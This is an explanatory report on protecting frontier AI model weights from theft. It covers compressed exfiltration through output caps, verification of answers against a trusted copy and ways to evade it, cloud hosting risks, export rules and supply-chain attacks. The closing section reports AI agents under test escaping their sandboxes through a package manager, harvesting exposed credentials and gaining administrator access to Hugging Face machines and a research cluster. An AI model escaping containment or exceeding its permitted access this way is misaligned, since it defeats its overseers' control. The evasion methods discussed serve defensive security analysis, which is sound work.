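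In the model, *p* is also the same however much the thief takes each day, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A real thief would have to go slowly enough to avoid attention but fast enough to finish.

### How small the file can get

The 16-fold figure comes from an experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, a public 1.5-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, restored it and trained it further on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount of text it had originally been trained on. It then scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. A model with random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. The knowledge had therefore survived in the compressed file, and the extra training had only made it usable again. When the model was compressed to the same size with a leading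 method designed for running compressed models quickly, it scored no better than guessing.

The knowledge test understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did. Brown and colleagues did not test long tasks such as writing software, where small errors add up and much of a frontier model's value lies.

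The larger model did worse. Compressing Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, to 1.52 bits per parameter cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, removing about half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers had retrained it on only 50 million tokens, one-twentieth as many as the small model, so the drop may reflect too little retraining rather than a limit on compressing larger models. A well-funded thief would pay for more retraining.

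The paper has less evidence for its higher compression ratios. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible. They base this on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, and did not run full tests of what the restored model could do. Their model of a leak uses 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. The nearest ratio they tested, about 28-fold on the small model, lowered its score on the knowledge test by 8 points, a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

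Defenders can reasonably plan for a thief who can shrink a file that stores each weight in two bytes by roughly 10 to 15 times and recover a somewhat weaker model. If larger models compress better, as the paper's measurements on the weights suggest, that range is too low for a frontier model. But the smallest frontier models are several hundred times the size of the one in the main experiment, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

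A developer can try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model this way, which would make the theft take 3 to 10% longer. At that rate, a leak of 12.5 days would take about 13 or 14.

They were more hopeful about forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record when and where each copy was made. Their mark carried 128 bits, enough for a timestamp and a location, and took a tenth of a second to compute on one GPU. It survived further training intact, so a developer who found a stolen model in use could tell which data centre it came from. That would help close the leak and support a legal case.

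The watermark survived training on 1.2 million tokens, but it has not been shown to survive the billion tokens used to repair the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 800 times as many. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen weights. It might be able to if a criminal posts them online, but not if an intelligence service runs the model on its own machines. Watermarking is still worthwhile because it takes only a tenth of a second per copy.

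### Text, pictures and video

The type of answer a service sends out can matter more than compression does. Brown and colleagues estimated leak times for a model roughly the size they assumed for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. They assumed up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, out of 100 million daily users, and that a tenth of the data in an answer could carry hidden weights. Their assumptions give these times:

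| What an average user receives | Data per user per day | Whole file | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The text figure was probably high for its time. The paper cites a February 2024 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. For 100 million users, that is 1,000 words each, compared with 5,000 words in ten pages. But people use these services more now, and software agents can read and write far more than a person.

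A service that sends only text is thus much easier to protect than one that sends video, even if they run the same model. The developer can keep part of this advantage by having the language model's server send only text to other machines, which turn it into speech or pictures for the customer. The limit on the language model's server can then stay low, however much video leaves the building. This arrangement doesn't suit a model that produces speech or images directly as well.

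The number of accounts matters just as much. If identity checks kept the thief to 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every time in the table would be 100 times longer. The time for text and images would rise from 3.7 days to about a year, and the time for video from seven minutes to about half a day. A company can start checking who its customers are straight away, without waiting for new detectors to be invented. These checks would hinder a state less than a criminal, because a state can supply false identities more easily.

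### Re-checking the answers against a trusted copy

A cap does not detect data hidden in answers, but Rinberg and colleagues propose a check that could. The outward-facing server logs every request and answer with its random seed. The trusted machine reruns a random sample of the requests with the same seeds and compares its answers with the logged ones. The security team investigates large differences.

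The check can take little compute because the machine doesn't have to write the answers again. It reads the finished text in one pass and calculates, at each position, what the model would have written next. Reading is usually 3 to 10 times faster than writing, and a small sample is enough to catch a crude thief. A data centre that sends out a terabyte a day in answers of 2 KB each sends 500 million answers. An intruder who filled whole answers with weights and took 200 days to steal a terabyte would need 2.5 million answers a day, or 0.5% of the total. A machine that checked 100,000 random answers a day would find about 500 of the intruder's on the first day.

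A careful thief would use only tokens that the check accepts, so the researchers asked how much information those tokens could still carry. Some freedom remains because hardware rounding occasionally makes even an honest server choose a different token. The researchers requested 1,000 answers to one prompt, with one seed, from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. At about 95% of positions in the answers, the next token was always the same. The figure was 99.8% for a public model on a machine they controlled. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a company runs its servers, and a company that ran them more uniformly could leave a thief less room.

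They then tested the check on four public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 ordinary chat prompts for each. The 0.5% limit comes from the largest model. It is an upper bound, and a real thief would probably manage less.

The 200-fold slowdown that follows from 0.5% assumes that the thief could otherwise use all the traffic, which is the right comparison for a server with no inspection. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief hiding weights in natural-looking text could use only a tenth of it, so the check would slow that thief about 20-fold. For the text-only service in the table, a leak that took 188 days would then take about ten years.

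The paper gives two different false alarm rates. The abstract has a rate below 10⁻², or one token in a hundred, and the list of contributions has 10⁻²%, or one in ten thousand. In a daily sample of 100,000 answers, or around 40 million tokens, the first rate would produce up to 400,000 false flags and the second about 4,000. Both are too many for people to check one by one, so the company has to add up the flags by account, by machine or over time. The researchers leave open which way is best, since they don't know how a thief would spread the leak.

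The paper also gives the daily traffic in its main example as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. At that rate, a terabyte would take eight days, not the one day the paper gives. Its figures work only if the unit is gigabytes, and elsewhere it assumes a terabyte of text a day.

The results are promising, but it is too early to rely on the exact percentage. The tests used ordinary chat prompts, which a thief might not choose, and the researchers call it an open question how much more data a thief could hide with carefully chosen prompts. The check worked slightly less well with 12,000-token prompts. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts the text and the large one approves it. Some versions accept more than one possible token, which would let a thief hide more data.

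### What the calculations take for granted

The results of both papers depend on conditions that an attacker would try to break.

An intruder who can take over the inference servers may be able to use the same flaw to take over the checking machine, which would make its verdicts unreliable. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it separate hardware and software, having another team run it and, if necessary, disconnecting it from the network most of the time. Because it can run slowly, its software can be simple enough for people to review closely. It also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives a thief another target, but it has to send out little more than its verdicts. At 10 MB a day, sending out a terabyte would take 274 years, and a file one-sixteenth that size would take 17.

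The check also depends on trustworthy logs and randomness. An intruder who can send an answer without logging it, or log a harmless answer and send another, avoids the check entirely. An intruder who knows which answers the checking machine will sample can hide data in the others. An intruder who can choose the random seeds can encode data in that choice while every token still looks normal, so the developer should generate the seeds on a system the inference server doesn't control. A company that has promised some customers not to store their text would have to exempt them from the check or change the promise.

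The check and its 0.5% bound cover only the text of replies, but data can also leave through side channels, such as their exact timing. Rinberg and colleagues exclude side channels from their analysis, and recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding their length. RAND asks for constant-time answers only at SL5, one level above the one where it limits output. A company could therefore meet the SL4 benchmark and still have a slow leak that neither its meter nor its checker would detect.

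Neither paper covers insiders who can carry the weights out on a drive. An administrator who can raise the egress limit or switch off an alarm is a less obvious problem. The company should require the same two approvals to change the limit as to change the code on the servers, or the limit will stop only outsiders.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that the company knows every route by which data can leave. Data centres send out much more than answers, including logs, backups, error reports and traffic to maintenance staff. Build machines and fine-tuning servers often have high-bandwidth connections because engineers move large files through them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has an encrypted backup needs only the key from the main system. The key is too small for any useful cap on outgoing data to stop. The company also sometimes has to send out the whole weights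 file, for instance to supply a new site, and a thief may be able to copy it then.

A developer can better protect its weights by listing all its connections, metering each one and closing those it doesn't need. This will probably slow a leak more than putting a better detector on a connection that already has one.

### The argument over output limits

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about output limits before the compression experiments and the re-checking scheme appeared. Results since then support parts of each side's position.

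The experts who thought limits on outbound data ineffective were right about limits used without other defences. A cap high enough for a large text service lets a compressed model out in hours, and one high enough for a service that sends a lot of video barely hinders theft.

The experts who called limits incredibly useful were right, provided the limits are combined with other measures. Without a cap, a thief could send the whole file before the checks caught it. With a cap, an inspected format and a random check, the thief has to work through customer accounts at a small fraction of the traffic, so the theft takes months instead of days. The measures also cover each other's weaknesses. If the checking machine misses a new way of hiding data, for example, the cap still limits how fast the thief can use it.

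How well a cap on outgoing data works depends on how much demand varies. Suppose a company sets its cap 20% above normal traffic, and a product launch doubles demand. It can make customers wait, or it can raise the cap on its busiest day, when unusual traffic is hardest to spot. If it sets the cap at double the normal level from the start, customers won't notice, but a thief can take more data every day. A text service can avoid most of this problem by keeping images and sound on separate machines. A company whose main product is live video faces a real conflict between serving customers and limiting theft, and the experts who feared severe harm to legitimate use may have had a case like this in mind.

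For text, limits on outgoing data now look worth having, provided the company does not rely on them alone. Greenblatt put the chance of a cheap guarantee at 25%, and the compression results since then are a reason to lower that estimate.

### What Anthropic has put in place

In its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, Anthropic listed controls on egress bandwidth among the measures protecting its weights, along with two-person approval and control over the software on staff computers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that these limits on outbound traffic were meant to prevent theft of the complete weights. Anthropic said it expected the limits eventually to become so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. This implies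 that they were not yet that low.

Companies rarely publish the numbers outsiders would need to redo the calculation: the cap, the normal traffic, and how much of that traffic is images or sound. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for lessons from implementing the re-checking scheme "in real-world settings", but don't name the company or say how much traffic the system covered.

The forum post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* quotes Anthropic's policy of the time, under which the ASL-3 measures covered theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The policy included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, and it excluded insiders working for a state. The measures therefore did not have to stop a state that singled out one developer and spent weeks leaking a compressed model through customer accounts.

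## Copies across regions and third-party clouds

Caps and checks on outgoing traffic work only where the developer can install them, and many copies of a frontier model sit in data centres that someone else owns. Jain and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all serve models from rented hardware, and so give up physical control of the machines that hold their weights.

### Why serving a model spreads it

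One reason companies keep copies of a model's weights in several places is electricity. Suppose a company needs 10,000 servers to answer its customers at the busiest hour. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200 GPUs at roughly 14 kilowatts, so the servers alone would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Few buildings have that much power to spare, so the company rents capacity wherever it can find it.

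AWS, Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into geographic regions. Customers of Bedrock, its service for AI models, can call a model from one region and get an answer that AWS computed in another. AWS's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a post written with OpenAI, describes this routing as "primarily a capacity mechanism". When one region is busy, AWS sends requests to another.

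The spare capacity may use different chips from the ones that trained the model. Jain and colleagues note that training mostly runs on uniform clusters, while serving has to use a mixture of hardware. Engineers may have to convert the weights for each kind of chip, and every converted version is another complete file to protect.

Distance adds only a short delay to each call to a model. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Mumbai and Oregon takes at least 120 milliseconds. Someone reading a long answer would not notice this, but someone in a live voice conversation might, and a software agent that called the model 300 times in a row would lose more than half a minute.

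Developers also copy weights to more places for legal and commercial reasons. Some banks, hospitals and public bodies are not allowed to send their data abroad, so a developer that wants their business needs a copy of the model in their country. Many companies prefer to buy AI through the cloud they already use, where it appears on the same bill and in the same logs as their other cloud services, so developers put copies on those clouds too.

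### Which clouds offer which models

Cloud providers list the regions where customers can use a model, but the weights may not be stored in all of them. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 17 regions, including São Paulo, Frankfurt and Tokyo, from which customers can call OpenAI's strongest model. Oregon is the only one where customers can have AWS process a request in the region it came from. The weights must therefore be in Oregon, and probably in at least one other region, since routing requests between regions would otherwise serve no purpose.

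Microsoft also sells Astra through its Azure cloud, in one version that may use data centres anywhere and another that stays within the United States. On both clouds, keeping requests within a region or country costs 10% more, at $55 per million output tokens instead of $50.

The evidence of copies abroad is better for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. AWS offers to route requests for them only among Indian regions, such as Mumbai and Hyderabad (*Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). A server needs a model's weights in memory to answer requests, so AWS must hold both models' weights in India.

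Anthropic sells Claude through the three largest clouds. Yun (2026) announced in June that Claude Fable 5 was available on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and on a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, in the Americas, Europe and Asia Pacific. Google Cloud also made the model generally available. Microsoft lists it as a preview and offers the more restricted Mythos 5 to selected customers. A cloud can run a model itself or pass requests on to the developer, so a catalogue entry does not show whose machines run the model.

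Governments get their own copies of some models. In August, Terra and Luna became available in both regions of GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for sensitive American government work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September (AWS, 2026). Since 2025, Google has also offered its Gemini models on machines in customers' own buildings, some with no internet connection. A remote thief would struggle to reach a disconnected machine, but Google's security team would also struggle to reach it if something went wrong.

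### Who can reach a copy at a host

A developer can rent machines and run its own software on them, but on Bedrock, OpenAI's models run on AWS's inference engine. AWS's 2025 documentation described copying each developer's model into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot access. Customers like this because the developer cannot read their prompts, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the servers or running its own checks on what leaves them.

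Administrators of the host's control plane, the system that manages a cloud's machines, keys and permissions, have the widest reach. They can grant access, copy stored data and install software on thousands of machines at once. A good host splits these powers among several people and logs their use, but the developer usually can't verify that it does.

Anyone who holds the encryption key can read the stored weights. In the simplest arrangement, the host creates and keeps the key. With customer-managed keys, the developer decides which programs may use the key and sees a log of each use, but the host still owns the service that enforces those decisions. A developer can also keep the key on its own hardware, so that the host has to request it whenever a server starts. The developer can then refuse if something looks wrong, but servers already running would keep the decrypted weights in memory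 until they were restarted. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure, within the limits of attestation.

**Physical staff** replace failed chips, disks and cables every day. A stolen disk holds only encrypted data, so an intelligence service would want a technician to attach a recording device to a live server or let someone else into the room. Many technicians and guards work for contractors. RAND recommends screening everyone with access to the weights every six months, which is hard to do when another company's contractor hires the staff.

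**The host's executives** rarely have logins that would let them copy the weights, but they can give orders to people who do. Some also have a commercial motive. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, hosts its models and competes with it. A cloud company caught copying a customer's model would risk losing every other customer. That risk is probably a stronger deterrent than the contract, though it is weaker if only a few people would ever know about the copying.

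**Governments** have legal power over the building, the staff or the company. Local police can arrive with a warrant, and local law may oblige employees to cooperate and keep quiet. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. A copy that AWS kept in Stockholm would be subject to both Swedish and American law.

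### Whether a developer is only as safe as its hosts

A developer's promise to protect its weights also covers the copies that other companies hold. The forum post that questioned Anthropic's compliance with its own security policy argued on this basis that Anthropic's weights could be no safer than its compute providers' data centres. The policy covered theft by corporate spies, and a cloud company is a corporation whose senior staff may be able to reach the weights without breaking in.

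Whether that amounts to a broken promise depends on whether those senior staff count as corporate spies, whom the policy covered, or as insiders, whom it covered only up to a point. Either way, Anthropic's training of its own employees, no matter how careful, can't protect against an administrator at a host who can copy the file.

Defenders of the clouds reply that a developer would protect its weights less well alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defended their systems against foreign intelligence services for many years, design some of their own security hardware and employ far more security specialists than any AI company could hire quickly. Amazon says its Nitro server design gives its staff no way to log in to the machines that run customers' programs or to read those machines' memory. NCC Group, a security firm that Amazon hired, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that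 contradicted this claim.

That is good evidence for a developer that rents machines and runs its own software. It is weaker evidence for Bedrock, where the programs belong to AWS, because the design can only keep a host out of its customers' programs.

The reply also depends on the cloud replacing something worse. Suppose a developer would lose its weights through its own data centres in 10% of years, and through a large cloud in 2%. Moving everything to one cloud would cut the yearly risk from 10% to 2%. If failures were unrelated, using three such clouds would raise the risk to about 6%, and keeping its own data centres as well would raise it to about 15%, more than the 10% it faced without any cloud. The quality of the big clouds therefore supports moving to one of them much more than it supports using all of them.

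### Three sites, thirty sites and a shared control plane

The same arithmetic applies to individual sites. If each site has a 1% chance per year of a compromise in which the weights are stolen, and these compromises are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site in a year is about 3% for three sites and 26% for 30 (1 − 0.99³⁰).

But the sites of one cloud are not independent, because administrators manage them through the same control plane. The table compares independent sites with two other cases. In the first, each site's 1% risk consists of 0.8% from the shared control plane and 0.2% that is local to the site. In the second, each site has its own 1% risk, and the control plane adds a further 5%, which someone assessing the buildings one by one had overlooked.

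| Sites | Independent failures | Most of the 1% is shared | Control plane adds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.4% | 8% |
| 30 | 26% | 6.6% | 30% |

In the middle column, a shared control plane makes it less likely that at least one site fails if the total risk per site stays the same, because the sites tend to fail together. But a developer in that position gains little by closing sites and can't get the risk below 0.8% without leaving the cloud. In the last column, going from 30 sites to one still leaves most of a 6% risk that guards and locks don't reduce.

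A shared control plane also removes one advantage of having many sites, which is that stealing the weights through a single site takes longer. If checks on a text service's traffic limit a thief to 5 GB a day across the whole service, stealing a terabyte takes 200 days. If 30 sites share the traffic equally, an intruder at one of them needs more than 16 years, but an intruder who controls all 30 still needs only 200 days. That intruder might not even have to hide the weights in customers' answers, because anyone who can order a copy for a new site can try to choose where it goes.

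Each cloud company has its own control plane, so the number of companies hosting the weights may matter more than the number of sites. If each control plane carried a 5% yearly risk, a developer using three unrelated clouds would face a yearly risk of about 14% from the control planes alone.

### The stolen Microsoft key

A 2023 attack by a hacking group that Microsoft traced to China showed how little location can matter. When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small signed file that other machines accept as proof of identity. The hackers had obtained one of the secret keys Microsoft used to sign these tokens, so they could forge tokens for anyone they chose.

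Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts only, but a flaw in the checking software let it work for organisations too. The hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023 and alerted Microsoft.

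The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. The company should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage. Nearly a year after the discovery of the breach, Microsoft still could not establish how the hackers got the key.

The theft is strong evidence against treating a cloud's sites as independent, because one old key opened accounts in many organisations and extra guards at the data centres would not have helped. It is weaker evidence that weights could be stolen the same way. The hackers read mail through a mail service, and nobody has shown that the key would have opened another customer's encrypted storage. Still, Microsoft was one of the companies a developer would have chosen for its security, so a large cloud provider's reputation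 is only limited evidence that it is secure.

### Data centres abroad

The Gulf states offer AI companies money, land and plentiful energy. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the state-backed Saudi company Humain and Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia.

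These projects create closer ties among several of the people who could reach a copy of the weights. When the partners announced Stargate UAE, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the UAE's national security adviser. An American operator can keep the keys and run the servers, but it would depend on a local company for the building and on the local government for permission to operate there.

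Access that the organisation approves is probably a greater danger than an open seizure. Even for the most capable attackers, RAND's experts gave a military seizure of a site only 2 out of 5, while approved access scored 5. An operator that saw soldiers arriving could cut the power, which would erase the decrypted weights from memory. A quiet request to a local partner, backed by a friendly government that the American company wants to please, would be harder to detect and awkward to refuse.

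A large data centre in the Gulf does not necessarily hold a developer's best model, even if customers there can use that model. In *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic's Claude models*, Basudan announced that customers in the UAE and Bahrain could use several Claude models through global routing, which lets AWS compute the answers in other countries. A site that runs only older or smaller models would be less valuable to a thief, but local customers would also have less reason to pay for it.

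### The American export rule on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling the export of weights, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, as measured by training operations. BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad with certain American-controlled chips.

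A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 foreign partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, and would presume denial elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not among the 18.

The export rules included security requirements. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described exceptions for approved users and low-risk destinations that met certain security measures. It also described conditions on how companies stored advanced models where the risk of diversion was higher. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train a covered model was supposed to ask whether the customers intended to export the model.

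The rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of places with a copy and raising the standard of storage there, because hackers don't apply for licences. This effect might have been substantial, since refusing a licence removes a site completely, while a security measure only makes it harder to attack. The threshold was a crude way to choose which models to protect, because a smaller model trained with better methods could be more dangerous than a larger one.

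The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps to repeal it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

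Commerce then used a different power against a single company. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026, which has the text of the letter).

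The June order treated use of a model much like possession of it. The 2025 rule had controlled the weights, so a company could have kept every copy in the United States and still answered questions from abroad. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The difference between use and possession matters greatly for theft, because a customer who receives an answer still doesn't have the weights.

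BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal also ended a programme that let foreign data centres get advance approval, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). No general American export category now covers weights specifically. Commerce can still write to an individual company, as it did to Anthropic, and older restrictions on embargoed countries and military users remain.

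The new rule, which is mainly about chips, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. It equals about 760 Nvidia H100s by the usual American measure of chip performance.

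The US government can therefore still influence where copies are kept, because a site needs advanced chips to serve a frontier model. The rule restored licence requirements for chip exports to a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. Such conditions could also cover the protection of weights, but they would apply site by site and would not cover data centres in countries that can import the chips without a licence.

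### Choosing where the best model runs

Routing lets a developer serve many countries from a few locations, as with Astra on AWS. Some customers can't accept routing, so the developer has to decide whether their business is worth another copy of the weights. The 10% surcharge for local processing is small compared with the loss of a frontier model, so it probably doesn't reflect the added risk of theft.

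A developer can also put a weaker model at its less secure sites. AWS's announcements for India and GovCloud covered GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but not Sol, the strongest of the family. The reason might be security or a shortage of chips. Anthropic, by contrast, allowed its new frontier model into GovCloud, though a region reserved for government work is a more defensible place for it than most.

When a developer does place a strong model with a host, the contract matters as much as the technology. A careful developer would insist on approving every bulk copy of the weights, keeping the encryption key outside the host's control plane, and sending its own staff to inspect the servers. It would also want the host to delete the weights when the model is retired, because unused copies are easy to forget.

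AWS has told customers that it will not retire Astra before 8 September 2027, a year after the model arrived on Bedrock. A thief who controls all 30 sites needs 200 days and could finish within that year, but one who controls a single site needs 16 years.

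## Suppliers: software, hardware and contractors

An AI company can rent from one cloud instead of three, but it can't do without suppliers. People it doesn't know write much of the code it uses, other firms make its chips and cooling equipment, and outside staff have accounts on its systems. An attacker who has failed to break into the company directly may find it easier to break into a supplier, and the company may then install the attacker's code itself.

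### How a supplier becomes a way in

RAND divides attacks through suppliers into three vectors. The first is the services and equipment that a company uses, such as accelerators, security keys, chat software and building wiring. The second is outside code that engineers build into the company's own programs, often as packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from public libraries. The third is vendors that hold the company's information or have access to its systems. An attacker can steal the information from such a vendor without entering the company's network.

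RAND lists sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain separately, among the AI-specific attacks. It includes tampering with accelerators, machine-learning software, training data labels or a model itself. The attacker may need less skill at finding flaws, because security in this field is lax, but more knowledge of machine learning. A tampered model could also help someone steal another model's weights. If a company uses a model to recognise hostile prompts or malicious network traffic, an attacker who can change that model's behaviour weakens the company's defences.

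RAND's experts rated equipment, outside code and machine-learning sabotage as much more promising routes for attackers than vendors that hold information, perhaps because few of those vendors have anything that would help an attacker reach the weights.

### Why nobody can inspect it all

Outside code often makes up most of an organisation's software. Suppose a developer's systems contain 30 million lines of it, and a careful reviewer can check 300 lines an hour. Checking it all once would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people, and many of the packages would have changed before they finished.

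Reviewers also miss flaws. The Log4Shell flaw went undisclosed for close to a decade in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. A survey that RAND cites found at least one known high-risk flaw in 48% of open-source codebases, a figure that excludes unreported flaws.

Developers cannot inspect some of what they depend on. Chip makers rarely publish their firmware, so customers have to trust that it is secure. RAND noted in 2024 that people were reporting serious flaws in graphics chip drivers at a high rate, and that no public programme paid outsiders to look for them. Suppliers also have their own suppliers, whom the developer may not know about.

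A company therefore relies on its suppliers' reputations for most of what it installs. Reputation is a reasonable guide to which suppliers are careful, but a state would most like to break into the well-regarded suppliers with many important customers.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, an American software company, sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and added hidden code to its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an altered version. The intruders went further into the networks of only a small share of those customers.

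According to RAND, the victims included Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply hardware and software to many AI companies. The attack also reached the Pentagon and CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency. The intruders forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which gave them access beyond the machines that ran Orion. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

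Only customers who installed the updates promptly were exposed. The digital signature didn't help, because a signature proves who released a program, not that the program is safe. It doesn't even prove who released the program if someone has stolen the signing key. RAND reports that attackers have signed hundreds of pieces of malware with keys stolen from Microsoft.

The SolarWinds attack is strong evidence that a state will go through a supplier to reach well-defended targets. The spies mostly wanted messages and documents, but network-monitoring software like SolarWinds' needs wide permissions, which would be very useful to an intruder looking for a weights file.

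### Tampered packages

The closest equivalent in AI development is an attack on PyTorch, one of the most widely used toolkits for building models. In late December 2022, an attacker put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, with the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version installed automatically. For several days, computers that installed the test version downloaded the attacker's package, which took sensitive data from them. The test version mainly interests people who want the newest features, so many of the victims probably worked on AI.

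In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to his test machines were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that the login software on some Linux systems loads. Whoever planted it had spent about two years making useful contributions under an assumed name until the project's overworked maintainer shared control. Freund found the backdoor before it reached most servers, but only because he investigated a delay that most people would have ignored.

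Attackers also imitate trusted names. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and spread software that steals passwords and keys. CipherWatch's headline gives the number of users reached as 244,000, though that count may include repeated and automatic downloads. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. Scanning the repository's files was not enough to expose the attack, because the program downloaded the harmful part from elsewhere when a user ran it. A researcher who ran it on a work computer could have exposed credentials for shared code or cloud accounts, which a thief could use as a first step toward stealing model weights.

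One defence is to wait before installing a new version, so that others may discover any tampering first. A two-week wait would have avoided the PyTorch package. It would not have helped against malicious code added to a popular JavaScript package in 2018, which nobody noticed for nearly two months, during which the package was downloaded 8 million times. Waiting also conflicts with RAND's advice to install critical updates within seven days. A company can install fixes for known flaws quickly and delay everything else, but an attacker who controls a supplier can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

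### When AI agents exploit the supply chain

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began with another company's software inside OpenAI. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack programs, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that could not reach the internet. The models still needed to install packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package manager from the company JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents built on the models exploited it to get out. Several kinds of weakness contributed:

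- Artifactory connected an isolated area to the internet. It was supposed only to fetch packages, but the agents found flaws that made it send other requests for them.
- People had left credentials exposed on the public internet. One agent collected 14 that allowed changes to Hugging Face accounts.
- Hugging Face's servers had unknown flaws in the way they processed users' files, which let the agents run commands on dozens of machines.
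- OpenAI's staff did not connect the warning signs. A team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled an Artifactory outage in July did not know what it meant.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. The alert that led investigators to them came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

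By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported virtual test machines. Controlling that cluster did not mean having a model's weights. The agents were looking for answers to their test, but an intelligence service with the same access could have looked for checkpoints. OpenAI responded in part by tightening control over access to weights.

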